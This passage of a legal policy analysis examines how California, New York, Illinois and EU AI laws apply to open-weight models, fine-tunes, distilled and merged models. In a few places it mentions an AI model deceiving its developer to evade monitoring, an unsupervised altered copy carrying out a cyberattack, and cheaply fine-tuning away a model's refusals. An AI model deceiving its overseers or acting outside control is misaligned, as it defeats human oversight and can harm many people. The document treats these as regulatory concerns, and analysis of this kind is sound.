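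A developer's revenue is combined with that of its affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the revenue threshold by moving its open releases into a small subsidiary. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. If a startup with $20 million in revenue belongs to a parent with $490 million, their combined revenue is $510 million and the startup is a large frontier developer. A minority investor without control is not an affiliate, although the statute does not define control.

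The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer's status can change overnight. A company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028. SB 53 gives it no extra time to write a framework. Illinois gives a company 90 days after it first qualifies before it must retain an auditor. A similar period for every upper-tier duty would help fast-growing startups without reducing safety much.

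### New York's connection test and university exemption

New York's amended RAISE Act has the same two tiers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. In the compromise, New York kept a limit on the Act's geographic scope and an exemption for universities, neither of which is in SB 53.

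The Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". MultiState suggests this limit could help protect the law from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may burden interstate trade. An open-weight model operates in New York as soon as someone there runs a copy, wherever its publisher does business.

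California has no such limit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads all three states' laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. On that reading, the connection test makes no difference to open releases. A legislature that wants the test to matter for them could tie it to what the publisher does in the state, such as training the model or selling services there.

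The exemption covers accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also covers Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York research institutions shared computing power. A university in Boston is not exempt, nor is an independent non-profit laboratory in Manhattan. A New York university that trains a model in order to sell it, or to use it in running its own hospital, may lose the exemption for that model.

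The exemption hardly matters at the present threshold, because few universities could afford a training run that large. It would matter much more in a bill that copied New York's wording but set a threshold of 10^23 or 10^24 operations. Its drafter would have to consider universities in other states, whose open models spread just as far.

The Illinois act has no exemption for universities, but like New York's, it defines "person" by a list that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". Both acts may therefore exclude state universities, though the Illinois act covers private ones. The University of Chicago could have duties that the University of Illinois does not, although a model from either would carry the same risks. If a legislature wants to exempt academic research, it should do so explicitly and for both public and private universities.

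Small frontier developers have somewhat heavier duties in New York and Illinois than in California. Both states require them to report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred. New York also lets its new office within the Department of Financial Services consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, so a startup's duties could grow without new legislation. In New York and in the Senate-passed version of the Illinois bill, penalties for reporting failures apply only to large frontier developers.

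### AB 2013 and a free fine-tune with a dozen users

Suppose the volunteer behind release A trained an existing image model on 800 drawings to imitate a certain style, and twelve people have downloaded the result. Goodwin (2025) points out that AB 2013 applies to individuals as well as companies and government agencies. Teaching a model a new style almost certainly changes its performance materially, so she has substantially modified it. Her page is open to the public, including Californians, and neither the price nor the number of downloads matters.

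AB 2013 covers her because none of its three exemptions applies. They cover systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace, and defence systems available only to a federal entity. There is no exemption for small developers, non-profits, research or open releases. She could have avoided the law by sharing the weights privately with a few friends, or by making a change too slight to be material.

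She has to post a summary of her training data that covers twelve items. Several are easy, such as the number of drawings, which she may give as a range, and the dates when she collected and first used them. Others require some legal judgement, such as whether the data include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and whether they include personal information as California's privacy law defines it.

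It's unclear whether she must also describe the data behind the original model. The duty concerns data "used by the developer to train" the system, and the law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, which suggests she only has to describe her 800 drawings. But the summary has to cover the datasets "used in the development of" the system, which could include the billions of images someone else used. If the original publisher never disclosed them, she can't either. A better-drafted law would limit a fine-tuner's disclosure to the data she added and have her link to the original publisher's summary, if there is one.

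An individual developer faces other problems. She has to post the summary on "the developer's internet website", but she may have only a page on a hosting platform, so the law should let her post it on the model's download page. The law also covers systems released since January 1, 2022, and Perkins Coie warned that developers might have to document training data retrospectively. A hobbyist who posted a model in 2023 may not have kept records of the training data.

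She also cannot tell how much detail is enough. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law requires "high-level" information without defining the term. The state is unlikely to pursue a hobbyist with twelve users, but nothing in the law's text protects her if it does.

There is a case for covering her. The illustrator whose drawings her model imitates might want the law to apply, since a fine-tune on one person's work can copy that person's style far more closely than a general model trained on billions of images. Two other arguments for the law don't have much to do with a free model that twelve people use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024) justified the law by saying that Californians could not see which data had trained which products, and so could not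 make informed decisions. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the law in court mainly as a check on large technology companies that keep such information to themselves.

A short form for developers below a revenue threshold would address most of the illustrator's concern. It could ask for the source of the added data and whether the data include copyrighted work or personal information. Other states that copy AB 2013 should keep in mind that xAI's challenge to it is unresolved. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the court refused to block the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

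### Releases A to D under both laws

The table assumes that the image model behind release A took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. How SB 53 applies to release C depends on whether the original model's training compute counts toward the fine-tuner's total, which is a separate drafting question.

| Release | SB 53 | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A: volunteer's image fine-tune, no revenue | Not covered | Covered; summary of the data she added, and possibly of the original data |
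| B: university's 7-billion-parameter text model | Not covered; training took 8.4×10^22 operations | Covered, whether the university is public or private |
| C: startup's fine-tune of a frontier model, $20 million revenue | Not covered if only its own 10^24 operations count; otherwise basic duties and no civil penalty under the AI chapter | Covered, with the same doubt about the original data as for A |
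| D: large company's frontier model, revenue above $500 million | Covered; full duties and penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Covered; summary of its training data |

Release E, the hub, makes these models available but did not train, produce or modify any of them, so it has no duties under either law merely for hosting them. Under AB 2013, the volunteer must address the same twelve items as the company behind release D, which has staff to do it.

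### Broader and narrower definitions in other states

MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* finds two patterns. Colorado's SB 205 and similar bills in other states cover a system's original creator and anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies it. The frontier laws in California and New York use computing power and revenue to single out the largest developers.

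AB 2013 is broader than Colorado's 2024 law in some respects. Colorado's definition covered only a person "doing business in this state", and the law's obligations centred on high-risk systems. A volunteer in Ohio who gave away an image model could argue that she did no business in Colorado and that nobody used her model for loan decisions. The Colorado law had no general exemption for non-profits, according to LexBlog. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that legislators substantially rewrote the law this year, so a drafter who borrows the 2024 definitions should first check what replaced them.

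A broad definition of "developer" is easier to defend when the duty is light. For example, a rule requiring everyone who publishes a model to name its base model could safely cover volunteers, who know the answer and can provide it in a minute. A rule requiring annual audits needs a much narrower definition.

If a bill needs a size threshold, revenue is a better measure for open releases than number of users. A publisher knows its previous year's revenue on the day it releases a model. It can count downloads from its own page, but it cannot know how many people run copies they got elsewhere.

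## Counting fine-tuned and distilled models

Whether SB 53 covers release C depends on whose computation the statute counts. The startup downloaded a model that took 2×10^26 operations to train, added 10^24 operations of fine-tuning and republished the result. A bill can make the original developer, the modifier or both responsible for the new version. If the drafter overlooks the question, the bill may leave no one responsible.

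The original developer would be responsible for versions it has never tested, while the modifier may know little about the model it started from. The modifier may also be a volunteer, but in release C it is a startup whose fine-tuning, at the prices assumed earlier, took about 694,000 processor-hours and cost $1.4 million.

### SB 1047's separate limit for fine-tuning

California's SB 1047 assigned responsibility for a fine-tuned model according to how much compute the fine-tuning used. Under the June 2024 version of the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer. Fine-tuning with less compute produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. Release C's fine-tuning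 used a thirtieth of the threshold, so the original developer would have been responsible for it.

The final bill added a cost condition. A fine-tune became a new covered model only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That much computation costs about $42 million at $2 per processor-hour, so the cost condition did not change who became a new developer.

It made a large difference elsewhere, because the California Legislature's final text also put the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million, which buys about 7.2×10^24 operations. Read literally, the bill treated fine-tunes between those two amounts of compute as derivatives and put cheaper ones, including release C, in neither class.

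This was probably a drafting mistake. Connecting a copy to other software made it a derivative regardless of cost, so a copy linked to a search engine counted, but one a startup had retrained for $1.4 million did not. A court might have closed the gap by treating release C as a covered model in its own right, since the original training run alone exceeded the main threshold.

Commentators read the clause differently. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi interpreted it as leaving the original developer responsible for any fine-tune below the limits. Inside Global Tech described fine-tuned derivatives as those made with *at least* 3×10^25 operations, the reverse of the text. A volunteer who spent $50 on fine-tuning could still be fairly sure that she was not a developer.

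### SB 53 adds the computation together

SB 53 has no separate limit for fine-tuning, so a modifier has to read two definitions in the California Legislature's text side by side:

- A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any further training or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".
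- A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained, or begun training, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used ..." enough computing power to meet that threshold.

Release C appears to be a frontier model, because its two training stages add up to 2.01×10^26 operations. But the startup itself has used only 10^24, one percent of the threshold, and "the person has used" most naturally refers to the startup's own computation. On that reading, the startup is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the Act. The same is true of any other small fine-tuner, however large the model it starts from.

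One could argue for the opposite reading, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. Anyone who trains on top of a frontier model might then be counted as having used all the compute that went into it. But this reading would make a hobbyist who spends $20 a frontier developer and leave the words "the person has used" with very little meaning. It would also conflict with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

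Gluck concludes that neither California's law nor New York's is meant to apply to small developers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law, which has the same definitions as California's, covers them. A state copying these definitions can remove the doubt by adding one sentence that excludes computation done by someone else from a person's own total.

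The original developer does not have to report on the startup's version either. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but here the startup deploys the modified version. SB 53 therefore doesn't require anyone to publish anything about this model, even though it is above the threshold.

When the original developer changes its own model, it has to decide whether the change is substantial. The Act does not define the term, but it requires large frontier developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide.

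Two developers can produce a frontier model that has no frontier developer. If a company trains a model with 9.9×10^25 operations and a startup adds 2×10^24, the total passes 10^26, but neither developer has used that much. This leaves a gap in coverage, but it also protects publishers of open weights, because a stranger's further training of their model cannot change their legal status. When a single developer does all the training, its operations are also added together, so one that uses 8×10^25 operations on a first training run and 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model.

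### Distilled models and the RAISE Act

Someone who distils a model may have only its outputs and not its weights. Suppose a company uses a dense 400-billion-parameter model to generate 3 trillion tokens of text, then trains a new 30-billion-parameter model on that text. Training the small model takes 6 × (3×10^10) × (3×10^12) = 5.4×10^23 operations and costs about $750,000. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2.4×10^24, more than four times as many. Together, the two steps use less than 3 percent of SB 53's threshold, although the small model may acquire many of the large one's abilities.

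The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was meant to cover such models. In the version the legislature passed, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computation for its final training run cost more than $5 million. The 30-billion-parameter model would have been well below that minimum. An earlier Senate print had no minimum in its distillation clause, so a student who distilled a frontier model for $50 would have made another frontier model under the bill.

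The passed bill placed duties only on a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million on one distilled model would have had a frontier model but no duties, since it would have needed seventeen such models to pass $100 million. In practice the clause would mainly have covered large companies that distil their own frontier models into smaller ones.

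The definition of distillation was also hard to apply. It covered only the use of a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A model of the same size would not have counted, however closely it imitated the original. It is unclear whether a court would have counted a small model that matched the large one in mathematics but did badly at everything else.

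The March 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause, and the New York State Senate's new text adopts SB 53's counting method. A distilled model will therefore count as a frontier model in New York only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. This spares publishers of small models a difficult legal question, but a large company will be able to publish a small and very capable distilled model without a transparency report.

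A state that wants to cover distillation could limit the duty to companies that distil their own frontier models. These companies know which model they used and what it can do, and they have usually assessed its risks already. An outsider who trains on text from the internet may not know that some of it came from a frontier model.

### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act regulates "providers" of general-purpose AI models, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible once someone else has fine-tuned one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the EU's term for large-scale risks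 from the most advanced models). The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For ordinary fine-tuning, this depends on the amount of data. The number of parameters is the same in both training runs, so the modifier crosses the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

The Commission first considered a fixed limit, which would have covered many more people. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* reports that the draft set this limit at about 3×10^21 operations, with a higher figure for models with systemic risk. Under the draft, a startup modifying a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have become a provider after training it on about 71 billion more tokens, at a cost of roughly $4,200.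 Under the final guidelines, the startup would have to train it on 5 trillion more tokens, at a cost of about $290,000.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and summarise only the data it added. California's AB 2013 has no such clear limit. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the modified model's risks. The original provider keeps its own duties, so both companies may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes.

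The guidelines are not binding law, although the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the test.

A purely relative limit works badly for the largest models. If the original took 10^27 operations to train, a company could use 3.3×10^26 operations to modify it, at a cost of about $460 million, without meeting the indicative test. SB 53 would treat the same company as a frontier developer because its own computation exceeds 10^26 operations. A bill can avoid the problem by setting the limit at a third of the original compute or a fixed figure, whichever is lower.

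A bill also needs a rule for models that are modified more than once. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, and each adds 30 percent to the compute already used to train it. The final version has used about 2.2 times the original compute, although each company added less than a third. The bill should specify whether added compute is compared with that of the first model or the latest one. It should also add together successive runs by the same person, so that nobody can avoid the limit by splitting one project into several runs.

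### Release C under each rule

| Rule | Limit for a modifier | Position of release C | Who answers for the modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | 3×10^25 operations | One thirtieth of the limit | Original developer |
| SB 1047, final | 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Below both figures | Unclear; on a literal reading, possibly nobody |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, probably counting only the modifier's own | Model above the threshold, startup at 1 percent of it | Probably nobody |
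| RAISE Act as passed | No fine-tuning rule; $5 million floor for distilled models, and $100 million in total spending for any duties | Not a distilled model; startup spent $1.4 million | Startup has no duties |
| EU guidelines | One third of the original, here 6.7×10^25 operations | 0.5 percent of the original | No new provider; original provider keeps its duties |

The startup has no developer duties under any of these rules, though there is some doubt about SB 53 and the law modelled on it. To become a provider under the EU test, it would have to do 67 times as much fine-tuning, which would cost about $93 million, more than four times its annual revenue. It still has to post a training-data summary under AB 2013.

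### Merged models

Hobbyists often make new models by averaging the weights of two existing ones, which requires no training. For models with 400 billion parameters, this takes roughly a trillion operations, which a single modern processor can do in a fraction of a second once it has loaded the files. The method usually works best when both models are derived from the same original model.

The Commission's guidelines count the computation that went into the weights being combined. Merging two models that each took 6×10^24 operations therefore gives a total of 1.2×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. The guidelines do not explain how to count a shared ancestor. If two startups each spend 10^24 operations on fine-tuning release D and someone merges the results, the total is 2.02×10^26 if D is counted once and 4.02×10^26 if it is counted twice.

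How the one-third test applies to a merger is also uncertain. The hobbyist has used almost no computation if the modification is only the averaging, but he may be far over the limit if it includes all the training behind the second model. SB 53 has a similar problem with the model's total, because it refers to "the original training run" as though there were only one. The hobbyist is safe, however, if the Act counts only computation he used himself.

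A bill that adds up computation across models should count the computation used for a shared ancestor model only once. It should also attribute to each person only the computation that person carried out or paid for.

### Models of unknown training compute

A modifier can work out its own computation from its cloud bills, but it often cannot find the original model's. Under the more likely reading of SB 53, this doesn't matter, since a startup that has used 10^24 operations knows it is below the threshold whatever model it began with. A relative limit is harder to apply because the modifier has to know the original model's computation to calculate a third of it.

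The Commission provides substitute figures for developers who modify a model but cannot know or estimate its original compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22. Release C would still be below the limit that applies to it, but by a factor of about three instead of 67.

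The substitute figures give certainty, but they can hold modifiers to a much lower limit because the original developer did not disclose its training compute. For a model that took 2×10^26 operations, the substitute limit is one-twentieth of the limit based on actual compute. A legislature could require covered developers to publish their training compute alongside the weights, which adds one number to a report they already have to write. Modifiers should be able to rely on that number even if it later proves wrong. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, and a state could allow a similar margin.

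### Cheap changes that raise the risk

High limits protect small fine-tuners, but they also exempt cheap modifications that make a model more dangerous. Suppose someone removes the refusals of a dense model with 400 billion parameters by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total. This takes 1.2×10^19 operations, or about eight processor-hours, and costs around $17. The EU compute limit for modifying release D is more than five million times higher.

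No compute limit that spares hobbyists can cover such a change. The Commission argues that a modification above the one-third threshold will probably alter a model significantly, and that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effect on systemic risk. That is a good reason to hold those who make large modifications responsible, but it does not show that small modifications are harmless. The guidelines' underlying test is whether capabilities or risk change significantly, which could in principle cover the $17 fine-tune. In its FAQ, however, the Commission tells modifiers that they become providers only above one third.

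Lowering the limit would not help much, because it would cover thousands of people who teach models new languages or drawing styles, while anyone planning a crime would ignore the paperwork. A duty based on what the modifier did would be better targeted. For example, a bill could require anyone who publishes a model after deliberately removing its safeguards to say so on the download page and name the original model. Researchers who remove refusals for legitimate testing could comply in a minute, and companies choosing a model would know that its safeguards had been removed.

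To guard against people who intend harm, the law has to rely mostly on the original developer, which can test the effect of cheap fine-tuning before it publishes the weights. SB 1047 required the developer's safety protocol to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications. The RAISE Act as passed also required tests of whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53's list of topics for a frontier AI framework has no equivalent item, so a large company can publish a framework that covers every item without discussing how someone could modify its open weights for $17.

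## Writing duties that can be met after the weights are public

The company behind release D, the large frontier model, can test it for as long as it likes before publication, because until then it holds the only copies. A year later, it cannot correct or switch off the copies on other people's machines. A drafter can therefore sort proposed duties by what the publisher must do and when it must do it.

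| What the duty requires | Examples | Can the company behind release D do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acts before release | Test for dangerous capabilities; publish a safety framework | Yes |
| Knowledge after release | Report incidents; answer questions about training data | Only if it has records or someone tells it |
| Control after release | Shut the model down; stop a particular user | Only for copies it runs itself |

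Common wording such as a duty to "prevent misuse" could mean training a model to refuse dangerous requests before release or stopping a particular criminal afterwards. Much of the dispute over SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, was about which copies of a model each duty covered.

### The shutdown requirement in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February. Before training a model above the bill's thresholds, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics called this a kill switch and argued that, together with the required safety evaluations, it could amount to a ban on open-source AI, since nobody can recall downloaded weights.

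Wiener denied this in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter to a startup accelerator and a venture capital firm that had criticised the bill. He wrote that he had always meant the requirement to cover only models in the developer's control, and that he had recently amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that he promised open-source developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned.

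The final text from the California Legislature defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The company behind release D would have needed a way to stop its own training runs and chatbot, but not the copies other people had downloaded. The same limit applied to the bill's cybersecurity duties for derivatives and to its 72-hour incident reports.

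The objection persisted after the amendment. In August, Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that the bill would require kill switches and hold original developers liable for downstream misuse. As a result, she said, developers would stop releasing open models. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener correctly replied that the bill's text imposed no shutdown duty once a model had left the developer's possession, but he did not answer her point about liability.

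The bill never defined "controlled". The company behind release D can delete the copy on its own download page, so it arguably controls that copy even though it is not running it. A drafter could avoid the argument by limiting a shutdown duty to copies running on machines that the developer owns or rents, or that it can disable without anyone else's help.

### The duty of care for modified copies

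SB 1047's main safety duty had no such limit. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent covered models and their derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whoever controlled them. They also could not release a model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

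Earlier versions had set a standard that was harder to interpret. Foley & Lardner (2024) described the July text as requiring a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that develop or host open software and models, complained that the bill defined this phrase mainly as not meaning full or practical certainty. Developers also had to identify tests that would provide this assurance for derivatives, many of which other people had not yet made. The three organisations compared the developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

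Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that if Meta had to vouch for altered versions of its Llama models, it might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private. Meta probably can't stop someone from fine-tuning the refusals out of a downloaded copy. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) described the bill as gradually phasing out open-source AI near the frontier.

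The penalties gave lawyers reason to be cautious. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For release D, with its assumed compute cost of $278 million, the maximum penalties would be about $28 million for a first violation and $83 million for a later one, plus any damages. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted this liability to others in return for access to the model, so a publisher could not have used its licence to make downloaders liable instead.

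Wiener replied that the bill added little risk because anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under tort law, whatever the developer's size. Only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047's safety provisions. He also pointed to measures that supported open development, including a seat for the open-source community on the board overseeing the new regulator. These are fair points, but a penalty based on training cost would still have been a new risk on top of private lawsuits.

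Before passing the bill in late August, the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Because these factors concern the developer's conduct, a catastrophe alone would not have proved a violation.

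The final text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled. These exclusions address much of the word-processor objection. A word processor does not materially enable a ransom note that its author could have written by hand, but a model might give an attacker expertise he could not otherwise get.

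Cheap fine-tuning remained a problem. If a company knew that someone could remove its model's refusals for $17, a court might ask whether publishing the weights had been reasonable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, that was a sign it should have been stopped. His argument is strong for a model that would help someone cause mass deaths once its refusals were removed, but weaker for one that helps attackers break into computer networks and helps defenders even more. The bill did not specify whether such benefits counted, and a cautious company would probably have assumed they might not.

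The bill was also unclear about when some duties ended. A developer had to file a statement of compliance every year while its model remained in public use, and downloaded weights can stay in use indefinitely. But the bill classed unmodified copies as derivatives and counted only derivatives under the developer's control, so the company behind release D could have argued that this duty ended when it withdrew the model. An explicit end date, such as five years after release, would have settled the question.

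### What the veto did and did not decide

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In his view, it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

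Newsom did not mention open source, open weights, shutdown or liability for modified copies in his veto message. Opponents of SB 1047 had raised all of these issues, but a drafter can't cite the veto as a ruling on any of them. Newsom agreed with Wiener that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. A bill written to meet his objection about smaller models could cover more open publishers than SB 1047 would have.

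### SB 53's duties for release D

SB 53, which California passed the following year, has no shutdown requirement and no general duty to prevent harm from modified copies. Before publishing the weights, the company behind release D can prepare most of the documents the law requires from it.

The transparency report is due by the time the model is released and can be part of the model card, the description that publishers usually post with the weights. Its seven basic items are simple facts that the company knows by then, and the licence for an open release already contains most of the restrictions on use that the report must list. The risk summaries that a large frontier developer must add also describe work done before release. The report must provide a contact channel, which is the only part that needs attention after publication and is one of the main ways the company will learn of incidents.

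The frontier AI framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds for a model's capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release. One topic, the security of unreleased weights, stops mattering for release D on the day its weights are published. Another, identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, needs different procedures once other people have copies.

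The company can choose procedures it will be able to follow. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. If the company copied a closed competitor's promise to suspend dangerous users' accounts, it could not keep that promise for downloaded copies. It could instead promise to post a warning, notify the main hosting platforms and publish a corrected version.

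The law's definition of catastrophic risk has three exclusions:

- Information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Repeating a procedure from a chemistry textbook would not count, but the company could not rely on the fact that another open-weight model already gave the same answer. SB 1047's version was more generous, since it disregarded only other covered models and their derivatives as sources.
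- Lawful activity of the federal government.
- Harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This protects the company if someone uses release D to design the menus of a hacking tool, but probably not if the tool relies on the model to plan its attacks.

None of these excludes harm from altered copies. A stranger's modified version of release D can still create a catastrophic risk if the original release would foreseeably and materially contribute to the harm. A careful company would therefore assess its model with the refusals removed, even though SB 53 does not list other people's changes to released weights among the topics a framework must cover.

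### What counts as discovering an incident

SB 53 gives developers 15 days after "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident but doesn't define "discovering".

Two of the four kinds of incident will rarely apply to a published model. One is when someone accesses or modifies the weights without authorisation, or steals them, and this leads to death or injury, but a permissive licence authorises anyone to download and change the weights. The other is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, which do not exist on a stranger's machine. The remaining two are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss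 of control of a model that causes death or injury. The law doesn't specify whose loss of control counts, and when a copy escapes its user's control, the publisher never controlled that copy. A bill could settle this by naming both the developer and the user.

Suppose an altered copy of release D, running without human supervision, carries out a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage. The 15 days could start on any of several dates.

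| Event | Date | Report due if this counts as discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher names the model in a blog post | March 3 | March 18 |
| An email about it reaches the company's contact address | March 5 | March 20 |
| An employee reads the email | March 12 | March 27 |
| Engineers confirm that the model was release D | March 24 | April 8 |

March 12 fits the law's text best. A company has not discovered something that none of its staff knows about, so the blog post and the unread email are probably too early. Waiting for confirmation is probably too late, because the law allows a company to amend its report as it learns more, which suggests the first report can be incomplete. The company might also never get confirmation, because it has no logs of the attack and identifying an altered model may require access to the attacker's machine.

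SB 1047 set a clearer starting point for the reporting deadline, which ran from when the developer learned of the incident or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. A bill covering open releases could use that test and add that a publisher need not monitor copies it doesn't run. To stop publishers from leaving warnings unread, the bill could treat a message to the published contact address as received after five working days.

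A business that runs a copy of release D for its own customers may have logs that the original developer lacks. SB 53 allows any member of the public to report an incident but does not require such a business to report one. A legislature that wants better information about open models could require reports from businesses that run them at large scale.

### AB 412 and records that may not exist

The difficulty with AB 412, a California bill on copyrighted training works, was that even a developer with perfect control of its model might not know which of billions of training files someone had registered with the US Copyright Office.

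Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced A.B. 412 in February 2025, and it passed the Assembly that May. It then became a two-year bill, which delayed further action until 2026 (Mullin, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, 2025). The May 28, 2026 version required developers to document the registered works they had used in training and to help copyright owners find out whether theirs were among them (California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026).

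The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, called the documentation duty impossible. In its letter to the committee's chair, EFF (2026) explained that the Copyright Office offers no way to run mass automated searches. The office's records often cover photographs or newspapers in groups, with little detail about each item. An owner may also register a work after the developer has searched. A single website can hold millions of posts and pictures with no reliable ownership information. EFF also objected that the exemption for universities and governments excluded other non-commercial work and independent developers who alter existing models.

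The bill's sponsors were the Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. At the June 8 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), Tim Friedlander of the voice actors' association compared training data to a supply chain. He said that the aerospace industry tracks billions of parts, so AI companies could reasonably track their data. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, testified that storage companies already sell software that finds duplicate and near-duplicate files, and gave the senators a working example.

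Zhao showed that a developer can search for a work once someone supplies it. That does not solve the problem EFF raised, of finding every registered work without being told what to look for. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that even a targeted search would make mistakes, because a method loose enough to recognise a cropped picture will sometimes match the wrong picture.

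Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments that removed the duty to catalogue works, though EFF's representative said the group still opposed the bill as printed while it studied the changes. Under the last version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), a copyright owner would send the developer a request with registration numbers. The developer would have 30 days to search the training datasets and other records it maintained and to list any of that owner's works it found. Copyright owners, who already know which registered works are theirs, would identify them instead of the developer.

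The volunteer behind release A could have met this duty for the 800 drawings she used, if she had kept them. She would not have had to search the billions of images used to train the original model, because she had no records of them. A reply that she found nothing could have misled an artist whose work was among those images, unless she explained what she had searched.

She would have been covered only if she could reasonably foresee commercial use of her model, which would be likely if its licence allowed such use. She could have avoided the duty if everything used to train the model was freely available to the public. But posting 800 copyrighted drawings to qualify could have infringed copyright.

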